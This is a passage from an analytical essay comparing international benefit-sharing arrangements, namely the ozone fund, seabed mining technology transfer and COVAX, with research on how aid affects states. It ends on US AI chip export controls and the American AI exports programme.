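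All 198 parties to the protocol have accepted binding limits, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). Vietnam joined in 1994 and has stopped using CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride.

A government that misses a target normally has to explain why to a compliance committee and agree on a plan to catch up, often with the fund's help. In more than three decades, the members have suspended a country's trading rights only once, in 2025, when they barred North Korea from trading in hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the chemicals that first replaced many CFCs. This could mean that countries complied very well or that the members were very tolerant of violations. Atmospheric measurements help show which, because they do not depend on what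 governments report.

### Illegal emissions from eastern China

CFC production should have ended everywhere by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They estimated that the area emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–17 than in 2008–12.

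Chinese foam manufacturers had meanwhile admitted to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. China closed the factories it had declared, but small illegal producers could still make money, and local officials either missed them or let them continue.

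Beijing questioned some of the findings but sent inspectors and shut down illegal plants. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. The episode shows a weakness in the fund's approach, since paying factories to close does not fund monitoring for new ones. China's response is also fairly good evidence that it supported the regime, because it could have denied everything and carried on, and other members had no easy way to punish it. It is hard to tell whether China acted out of commitment or embarrassment.

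A similar problem has appeared with HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants. Governments report lower emissions than atmospheric measurements indicate, and in 2025 the parties asked for more analysis of the gap. In July 2026 the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee decided to support pilot projects in atmospheric monitoring, according to the fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

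### Was it the money?

The economist Scott Barrett attributes much of the protocol's success to its trade restrictions. Members may not trade controlled chemicals with non-members, and the original text also provided for bans on products containing them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that a country loses little by staying out when few others belong, but loses its suppliers and customers once most of its trading partners have joined. Joining then becomes the better choice even for a government that cares little about ozone.

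Rich countries also had strong reasons to act without any bargain. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the country would gain more than $1 trillion even if it acted alone. Substitutes cost less than industry had feared, and some electronics firms saved money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs.

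The 1987 text already contained the trade restrictions, but China and India joined only after the London meeting had created the fund. This timing suggests that the money mattered to the two countries whose growth could have undone everyone else's cuts. But both had huge home markets, so they were less vulnerable to losing trade than most countries. South Korea, whose manufacturers relied on exporting refrigerators and electronics, fits Barrett's trade explanation better.

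Cheap substitutes cannot fully explain the outcome either, since the Chinese foam makers broke the law to avoid paying for them. In Barrett's account, the payments also mattered because they made joining worthwhile for poorer countries, while the trade rules stopped those countries from enjoying a healthier ozone layer without joining. Nearly every developing country faced the trade threat and qualified for the money at the same time, so researchers have no good comparison group for separating the two effects.

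The next three years may provide better evidence. In July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the United States and Australia complained that the last round of funding had far exceeded developing countries' needs, while China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted contributions to match the expert panel's estimate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives the panel's final estimate for 2027–29 as $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. In November the parties settled on $695 million. allAfrica reports that only $360 million of this is new and the rest is unspent money from earlier years.

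The new contributions are the smallest since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) also reported that President Trump wanted to cancel American funding for the protocol. If developing countries meet their targets anyway, either the expert panel overestimated the cost or the money mattered less than the fund's defenders think. If many fall behind, the case for the fund will look stronger.

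The bargain succeeded, but it also created new problems. The grace period let developing countries build factories that the fund later paid to convert. Some of the replacement chemicals, HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so members agreed to reduce those too in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Under the current rules, a firm that switched from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs with the fund's help can receive money to switch again. These problems are small compared with the damage to the ozone layer that the protocol prevented.

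### A compulsory sale on the seabed

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in potato-sized lumps of rock, called nodules, that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s many people expected companies to start mining them soon. Only a few rich countries had firms with the technology, so poorer states feared those firms would take the best sites before anyone else could compete.

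In the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, governments declared the seabed minerals beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. They planned an International Seabed Authority to control mining there and a mining company, the Enterprise, to do some of it on behalf of all states. A private company that wanted a site would have to propose an area big enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

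A reserved site would be useless without equipment and know-how. The convention therefore required private miners to sell the Enterprise the technology they were using, on fair commercial terms, if it could not buy something equivalent on the open market. Developing countries planning to mine a reserved site could claim the same right. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Member states would also finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

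The companies would have been paid for their technology, but they would have lost the right to refuse a sale. In January 1982 President Ronald Reagan objected to this, to the limits on production and to the lack of a guaranteed American say in the Authority's decisions. In April the United States and three other countries voted against the convention, while 130 voted for it. The United States, Britain and West Germany all declined to sign.

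By late 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, almost all from poorer states. They would have had to run an expensive organisation without the countries that had the money and the mining firms, so they gave way in a new agreement in 1994. It cancelled the compulsory sales and the duty to finance the Enterprise. The Enterprise and developing countries would instead buy technology on the open market or acquire it through joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask companies and their governments to cooperate.

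Most rich countries then joined the convention. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate never voted on it and the country did not join. Metal prices had fallen since the 1970s and nobody was ready to mine, so poorer states gave up little of immediate value. None left the convention over the concession. This suggests they valued a common set of rules more than this promise, or at least saw no way to make rich states keep it.

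No company has yet opened a commercial mine in the international seabed, which covers about 54 per cent of the ocean's area (Perkins Coie, *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point*, 2026). The Enterprise has never mined, and the Authority is still negotiating the rules for extraction. Developing countries have received training places and the chance to sponsor foreign companies. Two small Pacific states, Tonga and Naoero (long known in English as Nauru), sponsor subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. These subsidiaries are exploring sites reserved for developing countries.

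The dispute reopened in April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, began accepting combined applications for exploration licences and mining permits. The next day, The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, which partly overlaps the areas the company's other subsidiaries are exploring under Naoero's and Tonga's sponsorship.

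The company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups are suing over NOAA's handling of the application. If the company mines under an American permit, what the two Pacific states receive will depend more on their agreements with the company than on the treaty.

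The United States bases its claim to mine the international seabed on a 1980 American law and on never having joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Most other governments consider the seabed closed to mining without permission from the International Seabed Authority. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary international law requires even countries outside the convention to prevent pollution and to assess environmental damage before mining. Those duties would not settle who gets the minerals.

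The greatest threat to the seabed regime comes from the most powerful state, the United States. In 1982 it rejected rules that gave poorer countries a larger share, and it did not join even after the compulsory technology sales were removed. This fits Rauch's point that a dominant power can also be dissatisfied, and it suggests that removing a promise such a power finds too burdensome may not win its support.

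### Vaccines in 2021

The World Health Organization (WHO) and two international vaccine bodies, Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, set up COVAX in 2020 to buy Covid-19 vaccines for countries at every income level. Donors would pay for the doses going to 92 poorer economies. COVAX first aimed to supply enough doses for a fifth of each country's people, or about 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Unlike the seabed sales, COVAX promised finished products and left control of the technology with the manufacturers.

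COVAX delivered fewer than a billion doses in 2021. Rich governments had signed their own contracts before COVAX had much money, and some ordered enough to vaccinate their populations several times over. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India restricted exports that spring when infections surged at home. At the end of the year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich ones.

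Many doses that did arrive were leftovers. African health officials complained in November 2021 that donors gave little warning and sent vaccines close to their expiry date, and the next month poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason. COVAX was weakest that year, when vaccines were scarce and a fair share mattered most, but it did a great deal of good as a health programme. Supplies later became plentiful, and by the time it closed at the end of 2023 it had shipped nearly 2 billion doses. Gavi estimated that these had prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer economies.

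African governments stopped relying on it alone. The African Union arranged to buy up to 400 million doses directly from Johnson & Johnson and set a goal of making 60 per cent of Africa's vaccines on the continent by 2040. WHO backed a centre in South Africa to develop messenger-RNA vaccines and teach other countries to make them, after the leading producers declined to share their methods. Krasner's argument about vulnerability predicts this response, since countries that could not count on delivery tried to make their own vaccines.

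Poorer states did not, however, abandon the rules on reporting disease. In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa quickly published the genetic sequence of a new variant, Omicron. Within days, rich countries imposed travel bans. South Africa protested that it was being punished for openness, but its scientists kept sharing data. If broken promises quickly destroyed cooperation, it would probably have broken down then.

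In an earlier case, by contrast, Indonesia had leverage despite not being a great power, because it had samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus that every rich country's health service needed. It stopped sending them to WHO's laboratories around the beginning of 2007, after learning that a company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Negotiating a settlement took until 2011. Under it, flu vaccine manufacturers that use samples from WHO's laboratory network promise some of their products or other help in a pandemic.

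### The unfinished pandemic bargain

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States, which had left the talks. It would extend the flu bargain to other diseases. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would set aside a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests for WHO to distribute. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. The agreement also covers technology transfer, but only where the owner is willing.

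Governments left the details of this exchange to an annex, and they cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready. They missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and extended the talks, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reported. After a ninth round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) said they aimed to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, two years after the agreement's adoption.

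The central dispute is whether anyone could enforce the exchange. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want to let researchers and companies use genetic sequences anonymously. A firm could then develop a vaccine from a sequence that Indonesia or Botswana had uploaded, and nobody could show that the firm owed that country anything. Poorer countries want users to sign contracts first. Rich countries with large drug industries worry that paperwork and legal liability would slow research in an emergency.

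This is a commitment problem, but here the poorer state has to deliver first. A country gives up its leverage once it publishes a pathogen's genetic sequence, while the vaccines it expects in return do not yet exist and will be most scarce when it needs them. Poorer states remember 2021, so they trust verbal assurances less. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, writing for the campaign group Third World Network, reports that talks in September were calm and that views converged somewhat on which laboratories would take part and which pathogens would count, but that there was no consensus.

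Governments have so far kept negotiating, which is a kind of support for the international order. But poorer states now ask for enforceable terms where they might once have accepted a declaration of solidarity. COVAX's shortfall is only one likely cause, since the same demand came up in the dispute over Indonesian flu samples well before Covid-19.

### Why one promise held

| | Ozone | Seabed | Covid-19 vaccines |
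|---|---|---|---|
| What the giver had to provide | Money, in amounts set every three years | Companies' technology, whenever the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere | Money, and access to doses that were scarce at home |
| Who controlled delivery | A committee with equal numbers from rich and poorer states | An Authority with a majority of poorer states | Manufacturers, exporting governments and COVAX's managers |
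| Harm the giver feared | Skin cancer and other damage at home | None from a poorer state's lack of mining technology | New variants and a longer pandemic |

Only the ozone fund combined a limited cost, shared control and a harm that donors feared for themselves. Three cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed, but the vaccine case does show that a shared danger is not enough to make rich states share. Their governments feared new variants, and the money COVAX needed was tiny compared with what the pandemic was costing them. They still put their own citizens first, because sending a dose abroad in early 2021 meant that someone at home went without. The ozone fund did not force that choice, since helping an Indian factory stop using CFCs did not deprive Americans of refrigerators.

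Donors to the ozone fund could also measure what their money achieved. A recipient's own emissions damaged the ozone layer, and inspectors could count how many kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals it stopped using. Giving Malawi vaccines protects other countries too, but nobody can say which outbreak in Europe it prevented. People designing an AI fund could copy the ozone fund's committee more easily than they could find a result that is as easy to measure.

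Donors and recipients have equal votes on the ozone committee, so neither side has to trust the other with control. Rich states refused to put their technology at the disposal of a seabed authority in which poorer states had most of the votes, while in 2021 poorer states depended on decisions by foreign companies and governments for vaccines. Equal votes let recipients defend their interests without making donors fear an unlimited bill, but they do not guarantee generosity, as the small replenishment of 2026 shows.

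Tech Policy Press argues that past benefit sharing in health and space has rarely reduced imbalances of power. The ozone fund did not reduce them much either, which may be part of why it lasted. It paid poorer states only to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, and the equipment it provided gave them no new means to challenge the donors. In return, it secured support only for the ozone treaty. China remained an active member of the ozone regime while its rivalry with the United States grew, and North Korea belonged to it while building nuclear weapons.

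## Does receiving aid or technology change how states behave?

There are too few treaties like the ozone agreement to separate the effect of sharing from that of other events at the time. Researchers who study foreign aid have more data, often from a hundred or more countries over several decades. But most of it concerns money or food, not technology, and they have focused on behavior that is easy to count, such as votes at the United Nations.

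### What is a vote worth?

The UN Security Council can authorise sanctions and war. Ten of its fifteen members serve two-year terms and cannot serve consecutive terms. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to test whether developing countries received more American aid while they held a seat. They compared each country's aid in years with and without a seat between 1946 and 2001, so lasting differences between countries could not produce the result. On average, a seat raised American aid by 59 per cent, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to about 155 per cent.

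The timing is more convincing than the average. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the council, rose in the election year and during the term, and fell back afterwards. It also rose most when votes mattered most. Kuziemko and Werker ranked the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the United Nations and the Security Council. Countries campaign for seats years in advance, so they cannot arrange to serve during a crisis. In percentage terms, the estimated changes in American aid to council members were:

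| News coverage of the council | Main estimate | Leaving out years with no aid |
|---|---|---|
| Low | +3% | −41% |
| Medium | +61% | +33% |
| High | +170% | +40% |

The two columns differ so much because the method uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm. The main estimate therefore treats a year without aid as if it had one dollar of aid, which makes any change from no aid to some aid look enormous. Leaving out the years without aid cuts the most striking figure from 170 to 40 per cent, but members still received more aid when their votes were worth more.

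These figures don't show what the recipient did in return. Kuziemko and Werker point out that nobody can observe how a council member would have voted without the money, and that governments rarely put a resolution to a vote if they expect to lose. A later working paper, *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, uses council voting records from 1960 to 2015. It links votes for American positions to rewards, with allies receiving aid directly and less friendly states receiving loans from the International Monetary Fund, which American voters are less likely to notice. States can also be punished, as Yemen was when it lost American aid after refusing to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

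*Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?* (Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele, 2006) measures how often 143 countries voted with the United States in the General Assembly between 1973 and 2002. Washington may send more aid to countries that already agree with it, so the paper tries to isolate changes in US aid that were not a response to how countries voted. It uses an *instrumental variable*, something that moves with US aid but should have no other connection with voting. The instrument is aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which often help the same poor countries but do not seem to reward votes.

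Aid that a government could spend freely, such as general budget support and grants not tied to buying American goods, led it to vote with the United States more often. Aid for particular projects had no clear effect. The influence was small. One per cent more *programme aid*, which covers budget support, debt relief and some food aid, raised agreement by about 0.03 per cent, so a country that sided with the United States on 30 votes in every 100 might do so on 31 if its programme aid doubled. For budget support and untied grants, the effect more than doubled on votes that the State Department considered important.

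The main weakness is that the instrument, aid from the four smaller donors, predicts American aid poorly, which can make such estimates unreliable. Earlier studies of aid and General Assembly votes had reached conflicting results.

Aid seems to influence states more by buying their support than by inspiring gratitude. The extra aid to Security Council members rose when they joined and fell when they left, as one would expect if Washington was paying for something it needed at the time. If gratitude were the reason, other generous donors should have benefited too, but Dreher and colleagues found no reliable effect for aid from Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy or Japan. They quote the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who in 1962 called such transfers "a price paid for political services rendered or to be rendered". These findings don't rule out gratitude, since a government may be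 more grateful for money it controls.

Buying a state's support can be worth the money to the buyer but do little for international order. The support may last only as long as the payments, and other states may give less weight to a Security Council decision if they think its members were paid for their votes.

### Do people like the giver more?

In 2003 the United States began PEPFAR, a large programme to treat and prevent HIV in poorer countries. It is closer to sharing technology than budget support is, because it gave millions of people modern drugs that their own health services could not afford. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood, 2014) examines whether PEPFAR made people think better of the United States.

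The programme reached more than 80 developing countries, according to Dartmouth (2014), Horiuchi's university. Goldsmith and colleagues measured opinion with a Gallup question about whether people approved of American leaders' performance. They used the severity of each country's HIV problem as an instrument for aid, since it influenced how much help the country received. PRI's *Global health aid to fight HIV/AIDS boosts US's image abroad* (2016) reports that they found that opinion improved substantially between 2007 and 2010, which they attributed to aid that was targeted, sustained, effective and visible.

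That method works only if HIV affected opinions of the United States through the programme alone. The epidemic was worst in southern and eastern Africa, where people may have liked the United States for other reasons. Goldsmith and colleagues allowed for the change of president in 2009, but Barack Obama's Kenyan father may have made him more popular in that region than elsewhere.

American and Chinese aid had different effects on public opinion in Africa. *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (Blair, Marty and Roessler 2022) combined surveys from 38 African countries with the locations of aid projects. It compared people living near finished projects with people living near planned projects that were not yet complete. This comparison deals well with selection bias because donors had chosen both sets of locations.

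Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it, according to *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2022), a summary by Brown University's Watson Institute. American aid appeared to increase support for the United States and for liberal democratic values, such as belief in the importance of elections. Chinese aid did, however, increase support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers. Perhaps some people compared China with these earlier donors and preferred them, but the surveys cannot confirm this.

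The comparison of finished and unfinished projects has limits. Donors may start with the easiest sites, so places still waiting for a project may differ from those that already have one. The records also have gaps, and villagers may not know who paid for their road. Blair and colleagues deal with both problems in the supplementary materials for *Foreign Aid and Soft Power*.

Better opinions of a donor may influence governments. Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2014), in *Doing well by doing good*, a short account of the HIV study, mention their earlier finding that favourable foreign opinion can benefit a country's foreign policy. But the connection is loose. South Africa was among the largest recipients of American HIV funding, yet it often opposed Washington at the United Nations and joined Brazil, Russia, India and China in the BRICS group. This suggests that popular approval of the United States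 did not decide its foreign policy.

### Can food aid prolong a war?

*US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014) found that American food aid made civil conflict more common and longer, although it had no robust effect on whether new civil conflicts began. This is evidence against the idea that aid supports order by making poor countries less violent. The study's data covered 125 countries over 36 years, according to *Is Food Aid Helpful or Harmful in Conflict-Affected Areas?* (Jackson, 2014).

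Hungry, war-torn countries receive more food aid, so simply comparing countries would make the aid look harmful even if it helped. Nunn and Qian avoided this problem by using American wheat harvests. After a good harvest, the United States has more surplus wheat to give away, and countries that regularly receive its food aid get more of it. Wars in those countries don't affect American harvests, so if conflict increased among regular recipients after good harvests, relative to other countries, the additional food might be the cause. Nunn and Qian found that aid prolonged wars but did not start them, perhaps because armed groups can steal food to feed their fighters or sell it for weapons.

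Christian and Barrett (2024) argue in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* that the method has a serious flaw. Harvests and wars both have long cycles. If harvests grew for twenty years and then shrank, and wars among regular recipients happened to follow a similar path, the two would appear connected even if no wheat had been shipped. Thirty-six years of data may contain only one or two such cycles. When Christian and Barrett randomly reassigned the differences in aid on which the original estimate relied, the method still produced misleading results. They concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that food aid causes civil conflict.

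So Nunn and Qian's finding is a weak reason to oppose food aid. But Christian and Barrett's criticism does not show that food aid makes countries more peaceful, and theft by armed groups is still a danger.

### Phones in Africa and Iraq

Evidence about money and food may be a poor guide to the effects of communications technology, because food is soon eaten, while the technology can change how people organise for years. Mobile phones offer a better test, because they spread quickly through many poor countries and researchers can map their coverage.

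Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, found that small areas of Africa with mobile phone coverage had more organised violence than those without it. The association persisted when they allowed for lasting differences between countries and even between the small areas, according to a passage quoted on the political science website Good Authority. They think phones helped armed groups recruit and monitor members and coordinate attacks.

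In Iraq, by contrast, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* that better mobile coverage reduced insurgent attacks. They matched data on the country's mobile network from 2004 to 2009 with records of violence. Phones let residents report insurgents with less risk that their neighbours would see them, and gave the authorities calls to intercept.

Each study has a weakness that could exaggerate its result. Journalists hear about an attack more easily when witnesses have phones, so African areas with phone coverage may have had better reporting as well as more violence. In Iraq, phone companies may have preferred to build masts in districts they expected to become calmer. Iraq also had a large American force with equipment for intercepting calls that few African governments could match.

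Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, explain how both findings could be right. Phones help rebels coordinate but also help civilians inform on them, and which effect is larger varies from place to place. Insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked mobile networks, as one would expect if phones were hurting them. Insurgents in Iraq instead threatened companies that failed to keep the network working. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that phones reduced their attacks, unless each group valued its own phones and underestimated what its neighbours were telling the army.

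A resident's phone tip is useful only if the person who receives it is competent and trustworthy. A phone network may therefore strengthen a government with effective police and endanger one without them, which is consistent with Huntington's argument about weak institutions. A donor deciding whether to share a general-purpose technology would need to examine the recipient's institutions as well as the technology.

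Private companies built most of these networks to make money, so the phone studies are not about benefit sharing. They show what can happen when a technology arrives, but not how a government behaves towards a state that gave it the technology. The aid studies are about gifts, but mostly not gifts of technology.

### The missing evidence about relations between states

Almost none of this research measures the stability of the international order. *Buying Trouble* (2017), an article on aid to states with rivals, notes that relatively few scholars have studied how aid affects conflict, and that most of them have tried to explain conflict within states. Nunn and Qian did look at wars between states and found no robust effect, but such wars are rare, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

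Civil wars can send fighters or refugees across borders, but domestic upheaval does not always disturb international order, as South Korea's coups showed. A fall in civil violence is valuable in itself, but it is not evidence that a recipient state has become more willing to follow international rules.

Because donors choose their recipients, the more careful researchers look for events that donors did not plan but that affect aid, such as a good harvest or a crisis during a country's term on the Security Council. These events help researchers identify what aid causes, but each shows the effect of only one kind of transfer. For example, evidence on how surplus wheat affects a country at war is of very little use in predicting what a chip factory would do in Malaysia.

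Researchers also cannot compare this international order with a similar one in which rich countries shared more, because only one exists at a time. The nearest practical substitute would be to compare how well individual countries comply with international rules. For instance, some programmes help only countries below a certain income, so researchers could check whether countries just below the limit reported outbreaks faster, or opened more sites to inspectors, than those just above it.

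### What happens when aid stops?

*Foreign Aid Shocks as a Cause of Violent Armed Conflict* (Nielsen, Findley and colleagues, 2011) found, using statistics from many recipient countries, that severe falls in aid made armed conflict significantly more likely. AidData's *Aid shocks likely cause armed conflict* gives the example of the Tuareg, nomads on the edge of the Sahara whom aid helped survive drought in the 1970s and 1980s. When that aid collapsed in 1989, the government could no longer appease them, and Tuareg rebels took up arms.

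Nielsen and colleagues explain this with the commitment problem that Fearon described between states. An invented example shows how the same problem can arise between a government and rebels. Suppose aid keeps the government strong enough that potential rebels can get only 5 a year from it. A sudden cut in aid weakens the government, and the rebels could now win 15 a year for ten years by fighting. The government can offer them 15 this year, but it will go back to paying 5 once aid recovers. Fighting is worth 150 minus the cost of the war, while the peaceful offer is worth 15 plus nine payments of 5, or 60. The rebels will fight unless they expect the war to cost them more than 90.

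In this example, the cut in aid is dangerous because it is sudden and may not last. If aid fell slowly, the rebels would gain less from striking in any one year. If everyone knew the aid would never return, the government would stay weak and have more reason to keep paying the rebels. This resembles Powell's point that large, fast shifts in power are especially dangerous.

The pattern is harder to interpret because donors may leave a country when they see a war coming, in which case the approaching war causes the cut. The American cuts of 2025 are a better test because they came from a policy change in Washington and affected a whole continent at once. On 28 January the State Department ordered work to stop on projects funded by the United States Agency for International Development (USAID). According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the administration eliminated more than 90 per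 cent of foreign aid contracts, cutting about $60 billion in funding.

*Aiding Peace or Conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compares 870 African regions before and after the USAID cuts, using data from March 2024 to November 2025. In regions that had received the most aid, the probability of conflict rose by 3.1 percentage points relative to regions that had received none, according to the researchers' own account in Polity, *Do aid cuts fuel violent conflict in Africa?* (2026). A summary from the University of Chicago's Harris Public Policy, *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds*, reports a 12.3 per cent increase in the regions that had relied most heavily on USAID.

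These results are early, and other events may have affected them. Rwandan-backed rebels captured the Congolese city of Goma in the same week as the stop-work order, in an offensive that had started earlier. Eastern Congo had depended heavily on American aid, so some of the fighting there could easily look like an effect of the cuts. Rohner and colleagues also count riots and protests as well as battles, and people who lose a clinic may protest without taking up arms. Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026), who study the same cuts month by month, separate armed violence from protests and riots because a loss of aid may affect them differently.

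Hardship is a plausible link between the cuts and the violence. The economist Fabio Sabatini and his co-authors find that the cuts reduced night-time light, a common sign of economic activity, and worsened food shortages. Cuts to emergency relief and food assistance drove both effects. This explanation doesn't require rebels to expect that aid will return, so it may fit 2025 better than the bargaining argument.

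Withdrawing aid may matter more than how much was given, because recipients plan around what they already have. A ministry hires nurses, families store less grain, and a president promises money to a troubled region. A tenth more aid may pay for a few more nurses, but suddenly losing all of it disrupts many plans at once, before anyone has found a replacement. Withdrawal could have this effect even if the aid had done little to make the country peaceful. Rohner and colleagues caution in the Associated Press report that their findings show the effect of a sudden disruption and are not evidence that more aid reduces conflict.

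Good Authority reports that the Nielsen study recommends withdrawing aid gradually. A giver that promises to do this is safer to depend on but gives up some of its power to punish. A nuclear supplier's threat to cut off fuel, for example, would be much less frightening if supplies were to shrink slowly over ten years. A giver that keeps the power to leave overnight may gain obedience in ordinary years, but it may cause serious disorder if it ever carries out the threat.

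## What are powerful states and the UN offering in AI, and on what terms?

A country that runs its hospitals or tax office on foreign AI could lose access to it as abruptly as parts of Africa lost American aid in 2025. How often a supplier changes its terms may therefore matter as much as the amount it supplies. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US government changed the rules for exporting them several times between January 2025 and November 2026.

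### Who may buy American chips?

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set licensing requirements for advanced chips worldwide. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

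The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, such as Britain and Japan, could buy chips fairly freely, while China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The remaining countries, including Kenya, India and Switzerland, could each buy roughly 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027, or more if they accepted American security standards. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to those who agreed to safety and security measures.

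The rule never operated. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, which left the remaining controls open to dispute. Quartz (2026) reports that the dispute was over whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to acquire Nvidia's best chips without licences. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, confirmed in guidance that an older requirement still applied, and that companies with Chinese parents needed licences wherever they were located.

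Washington had meanwhile relaxed its terms for China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip with case-by-case review. A government guided only by relative gains would probably not have started by relaxing terms for its main rival.

The controls also reached AI systems that customers use remotely. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, the government applied export controls on 12 June 2026 to two new models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company said it had to restrict foreigners' access. Until then, the worry that an owner could cut off a recipient's access had been mostly theoretical, but this case showed that the owner's government could force it to do so.

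On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule and added new controls. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the main provisions. A data centre anywhere in the world must now get its chips under licence if it gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips, because American officials think buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. The department used a procedure that let it issue the rule without the usual notice and comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

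A Brazilian ministry planning a data centre would therefore have faced a national limit (on paper) in January 2025, no limit that May, and a licence requirement in November 2026. None of these rules included a commitment that the ministry could plan around for the ten or more years a data centre might operate, though smuggling is a real problem and there may have been good reasons for each change.

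The new requirement for the five countries exempts chips going to American companies that meet reporting rules. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than an Indonesian one to build a data centre in Indonesia. Indonesians could still rent computing power from the American company, but it would be accountable to the US government.

Political loyalty can also improve a buyer's terms. According to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the United States relaxed chip curbs for the United Arab Emirates "following support in Iran conflict". The Emirates are rich, so this was not help for a poor country, but it is the kind of reward that Kuziemko and Werker found in aid to Security Council members.

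### The American export menu

President Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports created the American AI Exports Program, which officials have since renamed the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose packages for foreign buyers. Each package must include chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for fields such as health or education, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*.

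The U.S. Department of Commerce calls the approved packages a "menu" that American officials will offer to buyers around the world. Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department chose 33 groups, including one led by the software company Salesforce. The chosen groups get diplomatic support, faster reviews of export licences and priority when officials refer projects for government finance, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026).

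The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out that being chosen does not give a group a contract, so by mid-November 2026 the programme had produced a list of packages for sale. Applications open on 30 November for a second kind of package, which covers only the parts needed for a particular deal. These may suit poorer buyers better, since few of them want a complete system.

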